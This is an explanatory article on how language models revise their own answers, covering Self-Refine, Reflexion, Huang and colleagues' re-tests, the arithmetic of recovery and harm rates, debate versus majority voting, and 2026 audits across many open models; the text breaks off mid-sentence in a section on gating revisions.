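# Self-correction in language models: how it works, how reliable it is and what users are told

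## What it means for a language model to correct itself

A large language model self-corrects when it revises text it has already written. This can happen when a user asks a chatbot "are you sure?" and gets a different answer, when a program sends each draft back to the model for review before anyone reads it, or when a model writes "wait" in the middle of a calculation and redoes the last line. Self-correction is attractive because it needs no human checker. But a second pass can replace a right answer with a wrong one as well as fix a mistake, so its value depends on how often it does each.

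### How earlier output becomes input

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the lengthened text. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop and the simplest rule for picking a token, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Chatbots commonly use sampling instead, where the program draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a 10% probability turns up about one time in ten. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most probable token, and at zero the program always picks that token.

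The probabilities come from training, which starts with pretraining on a large unlabeled corpus of text. A prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies, doesn't change the trained model. It affects the output only by being part of the input.

In the basic loop, a model cannot erase a token it has written. It can only add more text, and each new token is based on both the user's question and what the model has written so far. An error in line two of a calculation is therefore part of the input for line three. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) hypothesizes that the chance of recovering from an error depends on the evidence in the preceding text. If the model miscopies a number from the question, the right number is still there to copy again, but if the wrong number has already spread through several lines, its repetition looks like evidence that it is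 correct.

A developer who uses Anthropic's standard interface re-sends the whole conversation with each request, although a beta feature can now hold it on the server for a few minutes. The developer can write earlier turns and label them as the model's. So a model that "reviews its answer" in a new turn is reading text that is labeled as its own but that it may not have written.

### Three places where revision happens

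The most visible revision happens within a single response. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often write "wait" or "hmm" and then reconsider a step. They generally pick up this habit from their training text, although the usual explanation is reinforcement learning, which can make the habit more frequent once it exists. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts (often on the final answer alone), and an update makes the high-scoring text more likely. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models without the word, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of them. With fine-tuning,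 which is further training on chosen examples, 13 of 14 models picked up the word from other reasoning traces.

An outside program can also force a model to revise its response midway. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a checker extracts each mathematical claim as the model completes it. When a claim fails the check, a controller stops the model and deletes everything after the faulty step, but keeps the step. It then adds a sentence starting "Wait, the line above is not correct", with the two values that disagree, and the model continues from there. The controller can do this up to three times per question.

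Revision in a second call starts from a finished draft. A program or a user puts the draft into a new prompt with an instruction such as "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors", the wording used in Li's *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026). *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, describes three common stages: the model writes a draft, the model or something else writes feedback on it, and the model writes a refined version with the feedback in its context. Some methods skip the written feedback, or critique, and go straight to the new version. Revision in a second call is the easiest kind to score because it leaves two complete answers.

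Revision can also happen during training. A developer has a model draft answers and revise them, then trains on the revised versions so that the next model writes something like them at its first attempt. Developers can also train a model to review and revise, using examples of drafts, feedback and improved answers; Kamoi and colleagues found that many such methods needed more than 100,000 examples. They reserve the word "self-correction" for what happens when the model is in use, while *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, an overview in the magazine Communications of the ACM, also applies it to training. The broader usage can include cases where the user sees one answer and no revision.

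### What the reviewer has to go on

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the strict case, intrinsic self-correction, as a model revising its answer using only its own capabilities. The second call to the model contains the question, the draft and an instruction to look again, but no new information. External feedback is anything that adds new information, such as a search result, a failed software test, a person's remark or another model's opinion.

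An oracle label is a form of external feedback that exists only in experiments. The experimenter already knows the right answer and stops the revision when the model's answer matches it, so the model can't change a correct draft into a wrong one. This can be a useful diagnostic, but anyone who had such a label in practice wouldn't need the model's answer.

Comparisons can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Kamoi and colleagues point out that some methods give the reviewing step a search engine that the drafting step could have used too, or use a poor prompt for the draft and a good one for the review. The last answer is better than the first, but better instructions at the start might have produced the same improvement.

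Self-consistency means sampling several answers to the same question independently and taking the most common one. The model never gets a draft back as input, so it doesn't revise anything, but this is still a strong alternative to self-correction for the same computing time. Huang and colleagues report that a vote over nine samples raised an older GPT-3.5 model's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. A self-correction method that calls the model nine times ought to beat 88.2%, not just the 76.7% from a single answer.

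### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Li splits correction into three abilities: detecting that a solution contains an error, locating the step where it went wrong, and repairing it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses the same division. In Li's tests of three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, a model did not have to detect an error to repair it. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its own wrong solutions as wrong but repaired 29.1% of them, while GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% and repaired 26.8%.

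The likely explanation is that the figures come from separate prompts. When asked for a verdict, Haiku accepted nearly every solution. When asked to verify and correct, it may often have just solved the problem again and reached a better answer, which is Li's interpretation. Solving again can fix a wrong answer, but it risks replacing a right one with a wrong one. GPT-3.5's high detection figure should also be interpreted cautiously, since Li gave the models only wrong solutions to judge, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

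*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of five models from 2024 and early 2025. On a four-option mathematics task, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. The researchers then removed the need for detection by telling each model only whether its answer was right or wrong. A model that ruled out its wrong first choice and guessed among the other three options would correct 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o was at chance. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected about 17%, which is worse than guessing.

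Knowing where the error is helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that learned only that its answer was wrong repaired 16.9% of its errors; with hints from a detector that marked the suspect words, it repaired 19.9%. Bad hints can do damage. When Li fed the models their own guesses about the faulty step, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. (Li's abstract extends this to all three models, but in the results DeepSeek went up, from 5 repairs in 30 to 8.)

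Whether a model detects an error also depends on whose error it appears to be. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors in the user's text and in the model's own, and found that 14 non-reasoning models had a "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors in their own text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of a false claim identical and changed only the label giving its source. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected false arithmetic in 0% of cases when the claim was in its own reasoning, and in 86.7% when a copy appeared as an entry from an external memory. The samples are small (30 items per setting), and two models with reasoning switched on showed weaker effects. The score also counts only explicit rejection, and models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. Still, the failure can't simply be ignorance of arithmetic,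 because Llama rejected most of the same claims when their label changed.

### The arithmetic of a second pass

If someone scores a set of answers before and after revision, each question falls into one of four groups: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, or wrong to wrong. Only the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right groups affect the change in the total score.

Call the initial accuracy *a*. The recovery rate *r* is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate *h* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Out of *N* questions, (1 − *a*)*N* start out wrong, and revision repairs a fraction *r* of them. Another *aN* start out right, and revision spoils a fraction *h* of those. Subtract the losses from the gains, divide by *N*, and the result is

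change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) states this formula in an audit of 29 models, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) also derives it. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of questions whose first and second answers are both scored, regardless of why the answers changed.

A hypothetical reviewer has a recovery rate of 20% and a harm rate of 3%, which seems like a good trade-off, and receives 1,000 questions.

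| | Initial accuracy 50% | Initial accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 485 | 873 |
| Right to wrong | 15 | 27 |
| Wrong to right | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong to wrong | 400 | 80 |
| Final accuracy | 58.5% | 89.3% |
| Change | +8.5 points | −0.7 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but in the right-hand column it has only 100 errors to correct and 900 right answers that it could make wrong.

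Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when *r* = *a* / (1 − *a*) × *h*. At 90% initial accuracy the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.1, so revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than nine times the harm rate. Reitich gives the multiplier as 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. Since no recovery rate can exceed 100%, a reviewer that changes more than one in 19 right answers (about 5.3%) to wrong ones will lower accuracy at the 95% level, even if it corrects every wrong answer.

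One of Reitich's experiments shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it revises its answers. Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems and got 419 right. It then solved them again while shown a worked solution from another model, Mistral, which was a poor form of external feedback. It corrected 32 of its 81 errors, a recovery rate of 40%, but changed 114 of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, and would have fallen even if the model had corrected all 81 errors.

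If the experimenter uses oracle labels to keep the model from revising right answers, *h* in the formula is zero and the change in accuracy cannot be negative. Testing a reviewer only on wrong answers has the same effect. Li reports that GPT-3.5 repaired 67.9% of its errors over up to three rounds of reflection, but no right answers went through those rounds, so that figure doesn't show whether the procedure would raise accuracy overall.

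*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same calculation over several rounds, using each round's output as the next round's input. If the two rates stay fixed, accuracy approaches *r* / (*r* + *h*), regardless of where it started. For the invented reviewer, that limit is 20/23, or about 87%, so repeated rounds would raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 50% and lower that of one that starts at 90%. The rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds for Llama 3 8B Instruct, but that is unlikely to hold generally, because the errors that survive one round are probably harder to correct. Reitich also warns against treating the rates as properties of a model, since both can change with the questions, the instruction or the material in the prompt.

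### Why the first answer was not the right one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can fix an answer didn't give the right one to begin with. There are at least three possible explanations.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying two proposed factors is easy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a small language model learned to tell valid Hamiltonian cycles from invalid ones but generated no correct cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The paper also proves that a model need only raise the probability of right answers by a constant factor to score them above wrong ones, so answers that started with a tiny probability can remain very unlikely to be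 generated.

Researchers disagree about how far this extends beyond puzzles. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only for certain tasks, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the reviewer can check each name separately. For facts in general the advantage is less dependable. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found a robust gap between checking and producing, but only within a particular range of exposure to the data. Earlier work had found no gap on a standard set of factual questions. That seems intuitively right, because a model that never learned someone's birthplace has nothing to check the answer against.

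The second reply is that another pass adds computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of work per token, so a short answer may not contain enough steps, and a review adds more. This would explain why reviewing a short first answer helps. But a longer first attempt, or several independent ones, would also add computation, so the added computation is not a reason to prefer a review.

Tao and colleagues doubt that models gain much from reviewing their own answers. On their mathematics task, four of the five models did no better after a review than after a fresh run, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. They argue that without external information, a model that conditions on its own earlier answer cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right one. The measurements are useful, but the same argument would imply that working through a sum on paper doesn't help, since that adds no external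 information either, and it does help. The human annotators in the same experiment also saw only the question and an earlier answer, and their average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 83% to 88%.

The third reply is that some errors happen by chance. A program that samples tokens will occasionally draw an unlikely one, and the model then builds on it. A second draw will often avoid the error, and so will a vote over many draws, which is presumably part of why self-consistency works so well. Chance errors are surely common at higher temperatures. But chance can't explain every correction, because Li ran the models at temperature zero, where the program makes no random draws, and GPT-3.5 and Haiku still corrected more than a quarter of their errors when told to check their work.

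## Self-Refine and the 2023 experiments that re-tested it

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) introduced the best-known method for revising an answer in a second call. A single model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, with no extra training. The paper reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues tried this kind of revision on reasoning problems and found that accuracy mostly went down. Both sets of measurements are probably right. The results differ mostly because the two papers chose different tasks and compared the revised answers with different baselines.

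### Draft, feedback, rewrite

Self-Refine uses one model and three prompts. The model writes a draft in response to the first prompt. The second prompt contains the original request and the draft, and the model responds with feedback. The third contains the request and all drafts and feedback so far, so that the model can avoid repeating earlier mistakes. The model then writes a new version, which goes back into the feedback prompt.

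Write M for the model, x for the request, y₀ for the first draft, fb₀ for the feedback on it, and ‖ for joining pieces of text end to end. Round *t* of the loop is then

feedback: fbₜ = M(feedback prompt ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

rewrite: yₜ₊₁ = M(rewrite prompt ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

Each prompt also includes a few worked examples. Madaan and colleagues wrote the feedback examples to be specific, pointing to a particular phrase or line, and actionable, proposing a change. In one illustration, the model writes a Python function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the rewrite uses.

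The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds (no more than four in most experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. The output is normally the last version, but on some tasks quality goes up and down between rounds, so the program keeps the version with the highest score instead. For example, when the model looked for an acronym for a long title, it scored its results over four rounds at 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25.

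### Where the gains were

Madaan and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5, one of which they call ChatGPT, as well as GPT-4. These are the scores of the first draft and the final version for the two stronger models:

| Task | What the score measures | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Judge's preference | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Judge's preference | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
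| Speeding up a program | Share of programs optimized | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code readable | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | Share solved | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing an acronym | Judge's preference | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Using 20 to 30 given words | Share of words included | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

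The two preference scores in the dialogue row add up to 100 because a language model compared the first reply with the revised one and picked a winner. GPT-4's revised replies won about three comparisons in four, which is a much weaker result than a rise from 25% to 75% in the share of good replies. When people compared 100 pairs of GPT-4's replies, they preferred the revised one in 54 pairs and the first one in 16, and had no preference in the other 30.

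The content of the feedback mattered a lot for some tasks. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it rewrote without feedback. On program speed, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so feedback added little. Each extra round of refinement also helped less than the one before. On the task of writing with given words, the average score over the three models was 29.0 for the first draft, then 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after one, two and three rounds.

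Self-Refine's gains did not extend to math, where ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved by at most 0.2 points and the older GPT-3.5 model did not improve at all. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter of them were wrong. Such feedback does little harm but fixes few errors. When Madaan and colleagues used the correct answers to send only wrong solutions to the rewriting step, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9% for the older GPT-3.5 model, to 76.2% for ChatGPT and to 93.8% for GPT-4.

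Self-Refine also examined 35 cases from the math and program-speed tasks in which revision had failed. In 61% of these, the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it put the error in the wrong place. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%. A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, often couldn't produce feedback in the required format. When ChatGPT wrote the feedback and revised Vicuna's math drafts, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, but ChatGPT could have solved 74.8% of the problems by itself.

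### Reflexion carries a lesson into the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, describes a variant. The model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short note on what went wrong. The program then starts a new attempt with the note in the prompt. It usually keeps only the last one to three notes because prompt space is limited.

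One task in a text simulation of a household was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The model picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed to turn on the lamp. It then wrote a note that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1. It succeeded on the second attempt. Using notes like this, the model completed 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 trials.

How much of this counts as self-correction depends on the evaluator. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one (an oracle label), and the model retried only the questions it got wrong.

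The programming experiments are better evidence because the model wrote its own tests and Reflexion ran the code against them. GPT-4 solved 91% of HumanEval, a collection of Python problems, with Reflexion and 80% without it. But on a second collection, MBPP, Reflexion lowered the result from 80.1% to 77.1% because the tests missed more errors. Of the MBPP programs that passed the tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

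Shinn and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% at its first attempt and 68% with the full method. When it wrote notes but had no tests, it solved 52%, which is worse than not revising at all. Shinn and colleagues argued that the model couldn't tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some that worked. Huang and colleagues later found the same problem on a larger scale.

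### What happened without the answer key

Huang and colleagues chose three datasets on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Two were GSM8K, with 1,319 test problems, and CommonSenseQA, with 1,221 five-option questions about everyday knowledge. The third was the 100 HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used, which the models now had to answer from memory. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on every question. To save money, they tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on random samples of 200 questions from each of the two larger datasets.

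After the first answer, each review took two more calls to the model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the first two datasets, the second prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The third was an instruction to improve the answer based on the problems the model had found. Each model reviewed its answer at most twice.

| Model and dataset | First answer (%) | After one review | After two reviews | With oracle labels |
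|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
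| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

The last column reproduces the earlier successes. With labels, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. On CommonSenseQA, a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the remaining options, and picked again if that was also wrong, would fix half of the errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%. So nearly all of the gain on that benchmark could have come from the label.

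Without labels, no model ended above its first score on any dataset. On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. It began with only 9 wrong answers, so review could have added at most 9 right ones. Instead, it lost a net 8 right answers in the first review and another 5 in the second. Some of the smaller drops could be noise (2.5 points on CommonSenseQA is five questions), but GPT-3.5's fall from 75.8% to 38.1% on the full CommonSenseQA set is not.

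Two of the transcripts show how a model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days would cost $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it recalculated the daily cost as $2.50 but multiplied it by the 15 packs needed instead of the 30 days. It then apologized for its earlier "mistake" and changed its answer to $37.50.

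In the other transcript, the question is what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 first chose "puncture wound", which is correct, then switched to "competition" on the grounds that fencing swords usually have blunt tips. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often related to the question, so a model that searches for a reason to change its answer can usually find one.

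Huang and colleagues argue that the models failed because they couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a model's first answer is already close to the best it can do, and that asking it to find problems adds text that pulls it away from that answer without giving it any new information.

### Did the prompt ask for trouble?

Because "find problems" implies that there are problems, Huang and colleagues also tried three other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, including one which said that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. None raised accuracy. With the mildest, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo answered only one fewer question in 200 correctly on GSM8K, but Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one review and to 41.5% after two.

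Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, took the objection further. They argued that even the words "correct" and "incorrect" can influence a model, so they asked it whether the response gave the most appropriate answer. They also set the temperature to zero, whereas Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. On CommonSenseQA, a later version of GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 66.3% with the "find problems" prompt but scored 76.0% with the neutral prompt.

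So the prompt's wording did cause much of the damage, but the evidence that models can self-correct is weaker than Liu and colleagues' title suggests. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 gained about one correct answer out of 1,221 questions, and across six datasets the four main models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points on average. GPT-3.5's rise from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA was a striking exception. The neutral prompt seems mostly to have stopped the models from replacing right answers with wrong ones, without making them much better at fixing their mistakes.

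Temperature probably explains less. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero, and both still lost accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, higher temperatures hurt GPT-3.5's revisions but had little effect on GPT-4's.

### Debate against a simple vote

Huang and colleagues next criticized multi-agent debate for the number of responses it requires. In this method, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The team ran three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K. The first answers and one round of debate took six responses per question, and a second round brought the total to nine.

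Debate raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine. Voting over the same number of independent answers did better, scoring 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine, and a vote over only three reached 82.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the debate acted as a kind of vote in which the models, rather than a count, chose the answer, and that its gains were not evidence of self-correction.

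Later comparisons mostly agree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the effect of having several answers from that of discussing them, and found that majority voting accounted for most of the gain. Voting alone raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that more rounds of discussion before the vote made the final answers worse on StrategyQA, a question-answering dataset. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% on a hard set of exam questions when each copy revised its answer alone, and 60.7% when the copies debated.

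*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) has perhaps the most informative result, because it shows that debate can correct errors and still be a poor use of computing time. Small models that debated changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and they beat a single model by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks. But voting over nine independent samples matched debate on three tasks and beat it on the fourth. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, since each copy reread the others' answers in every round.

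There is at least one exception. *MADIAVE* (2025) compared methods for inferring a product's attributes from its picture and description, giving each method ten calls to GPT-4o. Debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%. *MADIAVE* proposes that one copy of the model can point out evidence that another missed, for example by connecting the package dimensions with what the picture shows. This seems plausible for tasks where the evidence is scattered, but a lead of 1.2 points on one task is weak evidence.

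A majority vote also needs answers that can match exactly, and five dialogue replies will all differ. Madaan and colleagues instead compared Self-Refine with extra sampling on such tasks. ChatGPT wrote four independent outputs, and human judges still preferred the refined one to all four. This answered the objection about extra compute better for open-ended writing than the debate papers did for math.

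### Instructions missing from the first prompt

Madaan and colleagues' results had a different weakness. In CommonGen-Hard, the task with 20 to 30 given words, the prompt for the first draft didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them. The feedback prompt then had the model identify missing words, so the requirement became clear only after the model had written its draft.

Huang and colleagues reran the task on GPT-3.5. With the original prompts, revision raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added one line to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included "\*ALL\*" of the words. With this change, the first draft scored 81.8% in a single call. Revising it with the Self-Refine prompts lowered the score to 75.1% and brought the total to seven calls.

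This is a fair criticism, but the new prompt changed more than one thing. It asked for a paragraph, which can fit 30 words much more easily than the single sentences given as examples in the original prompt. The examples in the Self-Refine rewriting prompt were also single sentences, so the model may have dropped words because it was shortening its text. The experiment shows that the original gain depended on a weak first prompt, but it is less convincing as evidence that revision harms this kind of writing.

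Kamoi and colleagues found similar faults in two other Self-Refine tasks. The first prompt for dialogue listed the traits of a desirable reply, but described an "interesting" one as "not interesting" and an "engaging" one as "not very engaging". Kamoi and colleagues treat this as intentional, but it looks more like a copying mistake, since Madaan and colleagues say they asked for replies that were good in all these respects. The first drafts would have suffered either way. For sentiment reversal, some examples in the first prompt showed the wrong task, while those in the rewriting prompt were all correct. GPT-4's three largest gains were on these two tasks and CommonGen-Hard.

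### When revision can be expected to work

Kamoi and colleagues' 2024 survey covers more than 40 papers and tries to explain why they disagree. It does this mainly by separating three questions that the papers had mixed together: whether a model can improve its own best first answer with no new information, whether it can do so with outside help, and whether the final answer beats what other methods produce with the same amount of compute. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

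Once they had set aside experiments with oracle labels or weak first prompts, Kamoi and colleagues found no major paper in which a model improved its answers on general tasks through prompting alone. They did find three conditions under which revision works:

- **The answer is much easier to check than to produce.** Besides lists of names, this includes tasks where a simple rule settles the matter. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check a proposed solution by working it out.
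- **Reliable feedback comes from outside the model**, for example from running a program.
- **Developers have trained the model to give feedback or revise**, usually on a large set of examples.

The survey identifies feedback as the bottleneck, since models could usually improve an answer once they had reliable comments on it. This fits Madaan and colleagues' finding that bad feedback caused 94% of the failures they counted. The survey doesn't conclude whether self-correction beats other methods that use the same amount of computation, because too few papers had compared them.

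Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning, and accepted that revision might help with the style or safety of a response. They suggest that a model can often tell whether a reply is inappropriate even when it can't find an error in its own reasoning. A missing required word, such as "piano", is also easier to spot than an error in a math solution, because checking the solution usually means redoing the math.

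Mistakes also do less harm in open-ended writing. If a reviewer replaces one good dialogue reply with another, the user loses nothing, but any change to a correct sum makes it wrong, so there is good reason to expect revision to be safer for style than for arithmetic. The size of the benefit is harder to know, partly because the first prompts were faulty and partly because judges may have preferred longer replies. Madaan and colleagues observed that the revised dialogue replies were generally more elaborate. Kamoi and colleagues list open-ended writing among the areas where intrinsic self-correction might work but researchers have hardly tested it.

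The results from Madaan, Shinn, Huang and their colleagues all describe models from 2023, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. By the time Kamoi and colleagues presented their survey at a conference in late 2024, OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model that could recognize and fix mistakes while it worked. Kamoi and colleagues maintained in their slides that the survey wasn't wrong. They explained that its conclusion applied to models without training designed for self-correction, and that o1 had probably had a great deal of such training.

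## Audits of 2026: when a second pass helps and when it harms

The 2023 experiments covered only a few models, but researchers have since run similar tests on many more. In September 2026, Zhang published results for 29 models whose weights anyone can download, the largest with 123 billion parameters. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Other work from 2025 and 2026 helps explain this near-even split. Whether revision lowers accuracy depends in large part on how easy an answer is to check and how much the model writes before it answers again.

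### Twenty-nine models, three tests

Zhang's audit used GSM8K, BoolQ (3,270 yes/no questions about short passages) and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Each model answered a question, then received it again with its answer and an instruction to check that answer. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

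Of the 20 BoolQ losses, 14 were under two percentage points. The largest was for Devstral 2, a coding model, which fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so the model must have either reversed most of its answers or written something that the scoring program couldn't parse as an answer.

Some other figures probably reflect the procedure more than the model. OLMo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K problems right both before and after revision, but the program kept the first answer unless the model explicitly asked for a change, and it kept 1,301 of the 1,319 first answers. On Corr2Cause, three models started at exactly 84.77%, probably the score for answering "no" every time. Qwen3-Coder-30B made the audit's largest gain on this test, rising from 56.1% to 83.7%. It may have reasoned better about causes, or it may have answered "no" more often the second time.

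### A large gain with a high harm rate

Zhang also reports how many answers changed in each direction for a few models. Three of these cases show how little the net change reveals about those counts.

| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 | 1,049 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 130 | 122 |
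| Right to wrong | 44 | 44 | 159 |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | +6.5 points | −1.1 points |

Llama 3.1 8B initially answered 230 of 1,319 questions correctly and 1,089 incorrectly. Revision fixed 381 of the wrong answers and made 44 of the right ones wrong. The net gain of 337 correct answers raised accuracy by 25.5 points, from 17.4% to 43.0%.

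The second pass made almost one in five right answers wrong. This is a high harm rate, and it did little damage here only because few of the first answers were right. By the earlier formula, the same recovery and harm rates would lower a starting accuracy of 85% by 11 points. Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ had the same recovery rate and a much lower harm rate, but it still lost accuracy because 89% of its first answers were right.

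The starting score of 17.4% is also suspiciously low for grade-school math, on which the older Llama 2 scored 62% in Huang and colleagues' tests. Many other models in the audit did badly too, including Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9%. They probably scored low because the first prompt left them little room to work through the problems. If so, the second pass was partly their first proper attempt, and a better first prompt might have produced much of the gain.

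Zhang tested how much the instruction matters by giving 11 models five versions of it on BoolQ, keeping their first answers fixed. The neutral version told the model to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two versions encouraged it, mildly or strongly, to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral one. Stronger pressure to switch added more errors than corrections. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' 2024 finding that neutral wording mainly prevents damage, although Zhang tested the instructions only on yes/no questions and gives no margins of error.

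### Rules for deciding when to revise

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a developer would want to revise only where it helps. Zhang tested a gate, a small statistical model that determines from the first answer whether to request a revision. Its inputs include the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words, the margin between "yes" and "no", and whether the answer came in the expected format. Zhang trained the gate on questions with known answers, but using it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

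A gate has two baselines to beat. Over a set of *N* questions,

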